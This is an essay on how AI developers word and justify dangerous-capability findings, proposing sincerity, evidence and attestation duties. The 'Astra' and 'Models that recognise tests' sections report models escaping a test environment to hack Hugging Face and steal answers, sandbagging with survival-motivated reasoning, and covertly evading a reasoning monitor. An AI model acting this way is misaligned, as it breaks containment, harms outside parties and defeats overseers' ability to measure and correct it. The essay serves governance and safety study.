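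OpenAI had published that interpretation on the day it released the model, in a note saying it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI always meant what it now says, it can't expect critics to take its word for it, because it clarified the wording just as the wording was about to count against it. The interpretation also mattered in practice, because OpenAI admitted that it monitored internal use only after the fact and that this monitoring would not have been an adequate safeguard against internal risks.

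OpenAI also treated two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. It assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. But it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. In the same system card, it described the model's performance in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement may still fall short of the level that matters, and OpenAI's advisory group had confirmed the negative finding. But a developer that takes precautions when its evidence is inconclusive should explain why it made an exception here, particularly since the exception removed a burdensome requirement.

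The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Alerts and staff surveys

Google DeepMind avoids some of the trouble with "treating as" by setting two thresholds. Its framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each, to warn the company that a model may soon reach the level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and later that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can believe that a model has reached an alert threshold, and support this with test scores, even if it is unsure about the danger itself. In this respect an alert resembles a conjecture that meets Simion's condition. But a company can remain in a state of alert for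 a long time, because an alert does not oblige it to decide whether the model has reached the critical level.

Anthropic has relied on the judgment of its own staff. Its 2024 policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models were too capable for most of the automated tests of this threshold to be informative. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 staff members, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

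A survey of this kind at least asks people what they believe, and sincerity norms require somebody to know that. The judgment of people who use a model every day may also be more informative than a test that every new model passes. But 16 colleagues are a small group, and they have much in common, including a financial interest in the company and perhaps some reluctance to say that a machine could do their work. The survey would carry more weight if Anthropic had fixed in advance how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold.

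### Astra

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and was treating as High. The other was a more capable, unreleased model. Several specialists told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, 2026) that OpenAI seemed to have a Critical model, in effect alleging that it had withheld the designation.

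Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had met the standard for Critical on a plain reading, since they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He also saw how OpenAI might disagree. One of the two conditions for Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as control over the core of an operating system. The other condition, a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal, has no such requirement, but people could argue over how hardened Hugging Face was. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the standard, the company did not answer the question but said it was carrying out a review.

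OpenAI partly answered this on August 7, writing that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not explain in that post why the attack fell short of the definition, and it gave no separate finding on the unreleased model, saying only that Astra had not been involved.

In the same post, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but published no results. It paused some internal work on Astra, tightened security, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Axios described "cannot rule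 out" as "a designation", so at least one news outlet did not separate a statement about evidence from a decision about status.

OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, with new security requirements in place. It designated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

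By September 1, OpenAI had specified the safeguards that its framework requires before work on a Critical model can continue, so the designation added little to the burdens it had already accepted. If it had designated Astra as Critical on August 7, it might have had to pause all work on the model. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer the weaker wording in August. But it has published nothing to suggest that its leaders already believed the stronger claim, and an evidential norm would have required them to wait for better tests.

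OpenAI described those tests in unusual detail. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find unknown flaws and exploit them. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's system card gave no dates for the tests, so outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI had the results before it made the designation.

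Irregular reported more limited results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the flaws were severe. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so the company must have generalised from one browser, one operating system and Astra's other results. That seems reasonable for software that runs on so many machines. OpenAI also published Irregular's contrary result, a disclosure that the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Omnicare* would favour. A sceptic could still accept every test result but deny that Astra met the literal definition.

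| Date | Model | OpenAI's wording on cybersecurity | What it claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "does not reach High" | The model is below the threshold |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | "does not reach High" | The model is below the threshold |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "treating as High" | The evidence does not exclude High |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | "cannot rule out" Critical | The evidence does not exclude Critical |
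| September 1, 2026 | Astra | "now believe Astra meets" Critical | The company believes it |
| September 3, 2026 | Astra | "determined that Astra reaches" Critical | The company has found it |

Until September 2026, OpenAI stated its negative findings flatly and hedged its positive ones. Its view that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do would seem to favor the reverse. The flat negatives rest on the argument that a model can't be High if it fails a test of a skill that High requires. This argument holds if the skill is in fact required and the model did as well on the test as it could.

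### Anthropic loosens the link between finding and safeguard

In February 2026, while OpenAI was defending its reading of its own framework, Anthropic changed what it must do if it finds that a model has reached a threshold. The 2024 policy required a specified set of safeguards for such a model. Version 3.0 lists the thresholds beside one column of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

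For models that could help a novice make known biological or chemical weapons, not much changed, because Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better. Its plans differ more from its recommendations at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of its critical development work, examine its models for bad tendencies, and publish the results. Its promise to delay a model until it can make the stronger argument applies only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

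Anthropic also changed the threshold from the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job to the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It made the change in the same month as the staff survey about entry-level researchers. The new threshold is much harder for anybody to assess than the old one, which Anthropic's employees could judge from daily experience.

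The effect on honesty could go either way. If a finding is less burdensome for the company, its leaders have less reason to avoid making one. In the new policy, Anthropic also promises reports that are "direct, candid, and informative", and commits to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are as bad. These commitments come close to a sincerity norm. But a finding that triggers fewer safeguards also protects people less, and candour about the danger does not make up for that.

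Anthropic must publish these Risk Reports every three to six months. It must also discuss an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. OpenAI's framework has no comparable deadline, though Anthropic's applies only once the company has made that determination. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

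A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it could speed up research to the new threshold. When a report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they are allowed to publish their disagreements. The strongest outside check therefore again depends on Anthropic first making a finding against itself.

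### Checking the evidence from outside

In mid-2025 Stein-Perlman reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. His main complaint was that models often did well on tests of dangerous skills, and the companies did not explain why such results were still reassuring. He also thought the companies were not getting the best performance out of their models and did not publish enough for outsiders to judge the size of the shortfall.

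OpenAI's reports have since improved on the first point. For Astra, OpenAI published the warning score for each biology test and explained where that score came from. The warning score for virology troubleshooting was 31 per cent, roughly what the best fifth of human experts achieve, and Astra scored about 56 per cent. Astra passed three of the four tests for High, although OpenAI suspects that two of those have become too easy to be informative. It passed none of the four for Critical. Readers can now follow the reasoning and disagree with it, which they could hardly do before.

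However, OpenAI's baselines have been inconsistent. It compared ChatGPT agent's virology score with an average human score of 40 per cent, but used a median expert score of 22.1 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and the 31 per cent line for Astra. On another test, which involves correcting laboratory protocols, the line has stayed at 54 per cent, but OpenAI described it as the experts' consensus score in 2025 and as their 80th percentile in 2026. There may be good reasons for these differences, such as changes to the questions or the scoring, but readers who want to know how much more dangerous models have become still have to work out which numbers are comparable.

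The thresholds for Critical are less definite. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and set most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also did not specify how the four tests combine. If Astra had passed one of them, a reader could not have predicted whether OpenAI would call it Critical, call the result inconclusive or replace the test. The earlier rule for High in cybersecurity, under which a model had to pass all three tests, left OpenAI much less discretion.

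In August 2025, researchers published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that addresses this problem. Developers who follow it describe how they built each test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how human experts scored. They also report which results would have overturned their conclusion and whether anyone inside the company disagreed with it. The last two items are especially useful for judging sincerity, because a developer can't easily explain away a result it named in advance, and reports of internal disagreement reveal something about the beliefs behind the official finding.

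Some claims can't be checked from published results. Stein-Perlman wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard for High models would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Reviewers with private access can check more. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the arguments, and readers of a finished announcement don't see that kind of disagreement.

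Even reviewers with good access are running short of useful tests. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI retired both its older benchmarks for High capability in cybersecurity before it tested Astra, because models had become too good at them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily Astra could escape monitoring. It reported that limited time had restricted the depth of its work and that it had not finished testing Astra as an agent. As tests stop being useful sooner, developers have to rely more on judgement, and outsiders have less evidence to compare that judgement with.

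### Models that recognise tests

All these findings depend on the model doing its best when tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to questions about biology and chemistry, a practice known as sandbagging. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall, but such a model's biology score may understate its ability.

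OpenAI tested how well it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling Astra to do it. Astra's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from about 85 to 69 per cent. A monitor then read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, the monitor caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 per cent with Astra. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

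Astra was following instructions in these experiments, and OpenAI did not report that it underperforms without being told to. The company did acknowledge that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show. Models also pick up clues that testers leave by accident. In one biology test, exactly one of the five candidate proteins in each question worked. OpenAI did not tell the models this, but some early versions inferred it from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". That error could have inflated their scores, whereas sandbagging lowers them, so test recognition can make a model look either more or less capable than it is.

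The problem is much worse for negative findings than for positive ones. Astra could not have broken into a hardened browser by pretending, so its Critical designation does not depend on whether it knew about the test. But OpenAI also found that Astra does not reach Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement, which the company defines as the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. In self-improvement, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, and the company placed this below its warning line. If a model could hide some of its ability without being caught, a score just under a line would be weak evidence that its ability was also below it.

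An evidential norm is therefore more demanding for a developer that clears a model than for one that designates it. To write honestly that a model is below a threshold, the developer needs reason to think the model tried to do well in testing. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results that cast doubt on whether Astra tried, but it still wrote that Astra "does not reach" High in self-improvement, without mentioning that doubt in the finding.

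### Beliefs and decisions that stay private

The published record contains companies' official positions and occasional remarks by their staff, but not the votes or written opinions of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. For Astra, OpenAI said that an internal report informed the group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient, but it published only a summary of that report. A member of the group may have thought in early August that Astra was already Critical, or in September that it was not, and either view would be consistent with everything OpenAI released.

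Test results can make a stated belief more or less plausible. After Astra broke into a fully protected browser, OpenAI's leaders very likely believed the model was extremely dangerous. ChatGPT agent's mixed results were compatible with almost any belief about its danger, and the precautionary wording let the leaders avoid stating theirs. Precautionary designations are therefore the easiest kind to make honestly, but they also provide the least evidence of what a company thinks.

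The record is also selective, because it includes the models that developers designated and the released models that they cleared, but few of the models that they kept internal. Counting every designation since May 2025 wouldn't show how many others a stricter developer would have made. The public heard about the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident because it attacked another company. If it had stayed inside its test environment, nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask whether it was Critical.

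## What a combined norm would require of a developer

A ban on lying does not cover models that developers never mention. A more useful rule would specify when developers must test a model, what they must report and when they must act on the result.

The combined norm leaves the developer the power to designate a model as dangerous, but requires each designation to rest on sincere findings supported by evidence. No philosopher, court or company has proposed the norm as a whole, though each of its seven duties has a precedent.

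| Duty | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Inquire before deciding, and by a deadline | Sarch on wilful ignorance; the European Union's two-week limit for notifying the Commission |
| State the finding, its confidence and its basis sincerely | Searle and Austin on verdicts; *Omnicare* |
| Designate whenever the finding meets a standard fixed in advance | Hart's scoring rule; Greenberg on acting on well-founded beliefs |
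| Give the real reason for any departure from the standard | The Supreme Court's ruling on the census |
| Publish a dated status when there is no designation | Grice and Goldberg on what people infer from silence |
| Correct the finding or status when the evidence changes | Rescorla's rule that speakers must defend or retract what they assert |
| Name the people who attest to the finding, and record dissent | Lackey on group belief; the STREAM reporting standard |

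Under this norm, as with Ho's judge, a finding concerns what the evidence would justify anyone in believing, not somebody's hunch.

Developers already do some of this. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic published its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic dated its determination and was candid about the difficulty, but readers still couldn't tell whether it put the chance of a crossing at 2 per cent or 40 per cent, or how high that chance would have to be before the company acted.

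A status also goes out of date, because people find better ways to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic's 2024 policy provides an example of an expiry date. According to the change log in the company's current policy, the 2024 version required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of how much training a model has had) or six months' worth of later improvements. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its staff to test often instead of well. The company also disclosed that it had once finished its tests three days late, a trivial lapse that it could report only because it had set a deadline.

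### How likely is likely enough

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy gives a probability at which the company would designate a model. Legal scholars have worked on the same problem for criminal trials, and a formula by one of them, John Kaplan, also applies to designations. The formula, set out in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, weighs the harm of convicting an innocent person against the harm of acquitting a guilty one.

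Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, F the loss from a needless designation, and M the loss from a missed one.

1. If the developer designates the model, the expected loss from a mistake is (1 − p) × F.
2. If it doesn't, the expected loss from a mistake is p × M.
3. Designating is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.
4. Rearranging gives the standard: designate when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

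If M is 19 times F, the standard is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent.

F and M each measure how much worse a wrong decision is than the right one. Suppose that safeguards for a model would cost $1 billion and, if the model has the capability, would prevent $20 billion of expected harm, such as a one in ten chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. A needless designation wastes the cost of the safeguards, so F is $1 billion. A missed designation allows $20 billion of expected harm but saves $1 billion on safeguards, so M is $19 billion. The 5 per cent standard is then the cost of the safeguards divided by the expected harm they would prevent.

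These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* reports that after more than fifty years of work, legal scholars still disagree about how to value the possible outcomes of a trial, and even about which equations to use. According to the MIT notes, the method doesn't assume utilitarianism, but someone must still put numbers on losses that fall on different people.

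A developer can't avoid this problem by refusing to choose a number. If it releases a model without safeguards at a 12 per cent risk, and has weighed the harms and burdens at all, it has in effect decided that the harm safeguards would prevent if the model is dangerous is less than about eight times the burden they would impose. People can also disagree a good deal about the ratio of M to F and still reach the same verdict on a model. If one critic thinks M is 9 times F and another thinks it is 39 times, their standards are 10 per cent and 2.5 per cent. Both would designate a model at 12 per cent as dangerous, but only the second would designate one at 4 per cent.

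A standard of 5 per cent would be outrageous in a criminal court, but a closer legal comparison is a preventive sanction, which restricts someone because of what they may do later. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, discusses proposals to set the standard for such sanctions by the same kind of calculation. The obvious objection to detaining someone on a 5 per cent chance is that it is unjust to a person who will probably never commit the crime. A company that has to delay a launch or add monitoring has a much weaker complaint, particularly if it chose to build the model.

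### A model at 12 per cent

Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and its evaluators put p at 12 per cent. The safeguards cost $1 billion, and the expected harm without them is 12 per cent of $20 billion, or $2.4 billion, so the public standard requires a designation.

The company pays for all the safeguards, but if the model caused a disaster, the company might bear only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Hospitals, insurers and strangers would bear the rest.

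| | Everyone's losses | The company's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguards | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm prevented if the model has the capability | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| M as a multiple of F | 19 | 4 |
| Standard for designating | 5% | 20% |
| Expected harm without safeguards, at p = 12% | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cheaper decision | Designate | Withhold |

The company withholds the designation and announces, "We believe that the model does not have this capability." Its leaders believe this, since they think it is 88 per cent likely. They have run proper tests and reported nothing false. The announcement satisfies a sincerity norm, and even if it proved wrong, the leaders could make a fair case that they had spoken in good faith and on reasonable grounds, as SB 53 requires. Yet withholding the designation leaves the public $1.4 billion worse off on average.

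Several of the other duties cover this case. If the developer has to state its confidence, it must publish the 12 per cent figure, and anyone who knows the standard can see that the model should be designated. If it has to apply a standard fixed in advance, it must designate the model. If its leaders still refuse, they have to give their real reason, and few executives would want to put their names to an admission that they refused because most of the harm would fall on other people.

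The leaders could honestly write: "We are designating this model Critical as a precaution. We put the chance that it has the capability at about 12 per cent, and our standard is 5 per cent."

Incentives like these exist in practice. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Karnofsky's account of the "wrong incentives" that Anthropic's old policy created around the consequences of declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. But a company's own standard exceeds the public one only if the company bears a larger share of F than of M. Some of the cost of safeguards falls on customers, and OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work. If customers bore half the cost in the example, the company's standard would fall to 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10 per cent, and the company would designate the model out of self-interest.

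The same mismatch affects testing. If a further test could reveal for certain whether the model has the capability, the public would pay for safeguards only 12 per cent of the time, so the average cost would fall from $1 billion to $0.12 billion, a saving of $0.88 billion. The company, which would otherwise withhold the designation and accept $0.6 billion of expected harm, would save only $0.48 billion. A test that cost $0.6 billion would be worth running for the public but not for the company. A duty to inquire therefore can't leave the developer to decide how much testing is worth paying for.

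The developer also should not choose the standard based on its own losses, because it could then publish a standard of 20 per cent and comply with it. The people who would suffer the harm need a say, most plausibly through a regulator. Anthropic itself thinks that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, a developer could at least publish its estimate of M relative to F, with reasons, before it has a model whose launch depends on that estimate.

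A developer could still change its standard later. Freezing the standard would prevent that, but early definitions are often poor. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A reasonable compromise is to let a developer revise its standard but require it to report results under both the old and new versions for any model it has already begun to test. If only the old version would have led to a designation, the developer should treat that as a departure and explain it.

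### Whether evidence makes sincerity redundant

A separate duty of sincerity may seem unnecessary if a developer must already report what its evidence supports and act on it. If the developer's estimate is sound, it hardly seems to matter whether anyone at the company believes it.

This is right about many cases. If leaders have a specific reason to distrust a reassuring test, that reason is evidence they are leaving out, so they already violate the evidential norm. But test results seldom support one exact figure. Two careful people might read the same results and put the chance at 4 per cent and 12 per cent. Suppose either reading is defensible, and the leaders think 12 but publish 4. Their evidence adequately supports the published figure, but they have still lied about the judgement on which the designation depends. Only a sincerity norm rules out that lie, or a false reason for a departure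 like the one in the census case.

Nobody can see what an executive believes, but a developer could collect evidence of it. Each member of an advisory group could write down an estimate of the risk before the group meets. If five members wrote 10, 12, 12, 15 and 20 per cent and the company published 4, it would have to explain the difference. The members could also predict the score on each test before they saw it. Threshold decisions are too rare to show whether someone is consistently too optimistic, but a model goes through many tests, so a pattern of low guesses would show up fairly soon. This method would work better on wishful thinkers than on liars, who could predict the scores honestly and understate only the final figure.

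### Who signs

The rules for company financial reports offer a working model for making particular people answerable. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must state that they have reviewed each report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

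Officers who had to certify only what was true "to their knowledge" could have benefited from knowing little. The Act limits this by also making them certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls. A similar certificate would deal with a chief executive who never opened the advisory group's report. If she had arranged not to see it, she could not truthfully certify that it had reached her through a working system.

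Even with a signature, insincerity is hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, found him responsible and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. Civil penalties are probably a more realistic threat than criminal ones for a false capability finding as well.

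The finding and the decision should be attested to by different people. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group could sign the finding and its probability, and the chief executive could sign the decision and the reason for it. Nobody would then have to work out what the company as a whole believes. Readers could also see when the chief executive had overruled the chair, because the chair's estimate of 12 per cent would appear beside the chief executive's decision not to act on it.

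Executives who are personally liable might respond by hedging. Their lawyers would have good reason to make "we cannot rule out" the standard wording for all models, and readers would soon learn nothing from it. Requiring a probability makes hedging harder, because 12 per cent and 3 per cent have different consequences under the standard. An executive could still inflate every estimate to be safe, which would lead to unnecessary safeguards. An exception for honest and reasonable mistakes, like the one in SB 53, would reduce this temptation. So would asking signatories to certify plain facts, such as which tests the evaluators ran and who disagreed with the finding.

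Employees who disagree with a declaration need a way to get their objections past the people who signed it. When Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, they must send the board both the report and the internal criticism of it. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version, which they can compare with the public one. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. A public finding could also include the number of dissenters and their main reason, without naming them.

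### Arguments in place of test scores

In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, operators often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic moved toward this approach in 2024. It had specified its tests in advance but found that the most accurate tests changed too often, so it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that they may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

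A developer can fix a probability threshold in advance without fixing the tests. The evaluators then have to argue that, given whatever evidence they have, the chance of a dangerous capability is below 5 per cent.

An argument is easier to attack when its steps are set out. Suppose a developer claims its model can't break into hardened systems because the model failed a set of hacking tasks. The argument has three steps, and the evaluators estimate the chance that each is wrong.

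| Step | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Anyone who can break into hardened systems can do these tasks | 2% |
| The model tried to do them | 3% |
| Attackers could not get much more out of the model than the testers did | 1% |

If all three steps hold, the model lacks the capability. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2 + 3 + 1, or 6 per cent, so the argument shows only that p is no higher than 6 per cent. The true figure may be well below that, since the model may not be dangerous even if a step is wrong. But the developer has not yet met a standard of 5 per cent, and the easiest improvement may be better evidence that the model was trying. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework suggests finding a way of testing that overcomes this or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

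A safety case can also end up defending a conclusion that everyone already holds. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who had prepared the safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and missed the dangers that led to the fire. They don't seem to have been lying, but they looked for evidence that the aircraft was safe and found it.

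A useful protection is to assign someone to argue against the developer's finding. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and the combined norm would have the developer publish that case next to its finding. This will become more important as AI systems do more of the research behind safety assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers assessing models that can automate research consider whether those models have manipulated the evidence.

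### What an outside reviewer can check

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine how an independent party could check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the policy is good enough to control the risk.

A compliance review can check whether a developer has followed much of the combined norm. A reviewer can establish whether the members of the advisory group wrote down their estimates before they met, whether the company finished its tests by the deadline and whether the figure it published matches its records. The reviewer does not need to know whether 12 per cent was the right estimate to do this. Someone else would have to judge whether 5 per cent is a sensible standard.

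The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer sees. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer reads documents such as public statements and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. That would reveal almost nothing about sincerity. To learn whether leaders believed a finding, a reviewer needs internal reports and interviews with staff. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves. Staff who expect an outsider to read their notes may stop writing down their doubts. This is another reason to require an estimate from every member of the group, because a missing estimate is easy to notice.

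Anthropic commits to commissioning a compliance review about once a year, covering its main procedures but not "substantive outcomes". Even the most comprehensive approach Homewood and colleagues suggest has a review every 12 months, which is too slow for individual designations. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, so a yearly review would probably have come too late to affect the decision. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by particular events, and a threshold decision is an obvious trigger. The reviewer could check a short list of facts before release and leave the rest for the yearly review.

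The Gujarat experiment suggests that letting the developer alone choose and pay the reviewer would be unwise. Anthropic requires its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to approve the outside experts who review its Risk Reports. Its policy does not require the Trust to approve whoever conducts the yearly compliance review.

### Too many designations, or too few tests

A low standard will produce many needless designations. Among models with a 5 per cent chance of having the capability, about 19 in 20 will lack it. The formula already includes the burden of their safeguards, but it may leave out the harm done when people start ignoring designations.

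Anthropic has described a similar situation, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, and found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act. A designation that comes with a probability would help, because a government could ignore most models at 6 per cent and still respond urgently to one at 90. It can't do that if both are labelled only "Critical". Stating the probability sincerely also makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its model's powers for publicity.

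A developer that must publish its estimate may avoid making one, so the norm needs a default. If the developer has not finished its tests by the deadline, it should designate the model as dangerous and say that it did so because the tests are unfinished. Unfinished tests then lead to the same safeguards as a bad result, and only a good result avoids them. The default should be milder for models that are plainly far from any threshold. If a small model performs worse than one the developer has already cleared, a written comparison of the two should be enough, without a month of expert testing.

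### Attackers and rivals

When a developer announces that a model can break into hardened systems, thieves learn that the model is worth stealing. A review adds to the danger by giving outsiders access to confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as supervised reading rooms and a log of every file a reviewer opens. Checking compliance with the combined norm is also less risky than checking a company's security, because the reviewer needs to see votes and memos but not the model's weights or the layout of the company's computer systems.

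The public doesn't need a description of the attack either. A status could consist of the area of risk, the probability, the date and the names of the people who attest to it. If even that would be dangerous before the model is secure, the developer could tell the government at once and the public a few weeks later, on a date it can't postpone on its own. The delay would leave defenders less time to prepare, as well as leaving thieves less time to steal the model.

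Competition is a more serious difficulty. A developer that follows the norm may lose business to one that doesn't, and the public may be no safer if the rival's model is just as dangerous. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

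A competitor's conduct can change what precautions a developer should take, but it does not change the capabilities of the developer's model. Suppose a competitor has already released an equally capable model with no protections, so the safeguards in the earlier example would now prevent only $5 billion of harm instead of $20 billion. The public standard then rises from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, and a model at 12 per cent may no longer need the full set of safeguards. The developer should still publish the 12 per cent figure and state that it is departing from its usual standard because of the competitor. Anthropic has a related rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

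Every developer could use this excuse at once, each pointing to the others. Requiring developers to give their real reason doesn't prevent that, but it puts each developer's excuse on record with a name and date. If several developers published the same reason for weakening their safeguards, a legislature would have signed statements from those developers that they could not solve the problem alone.
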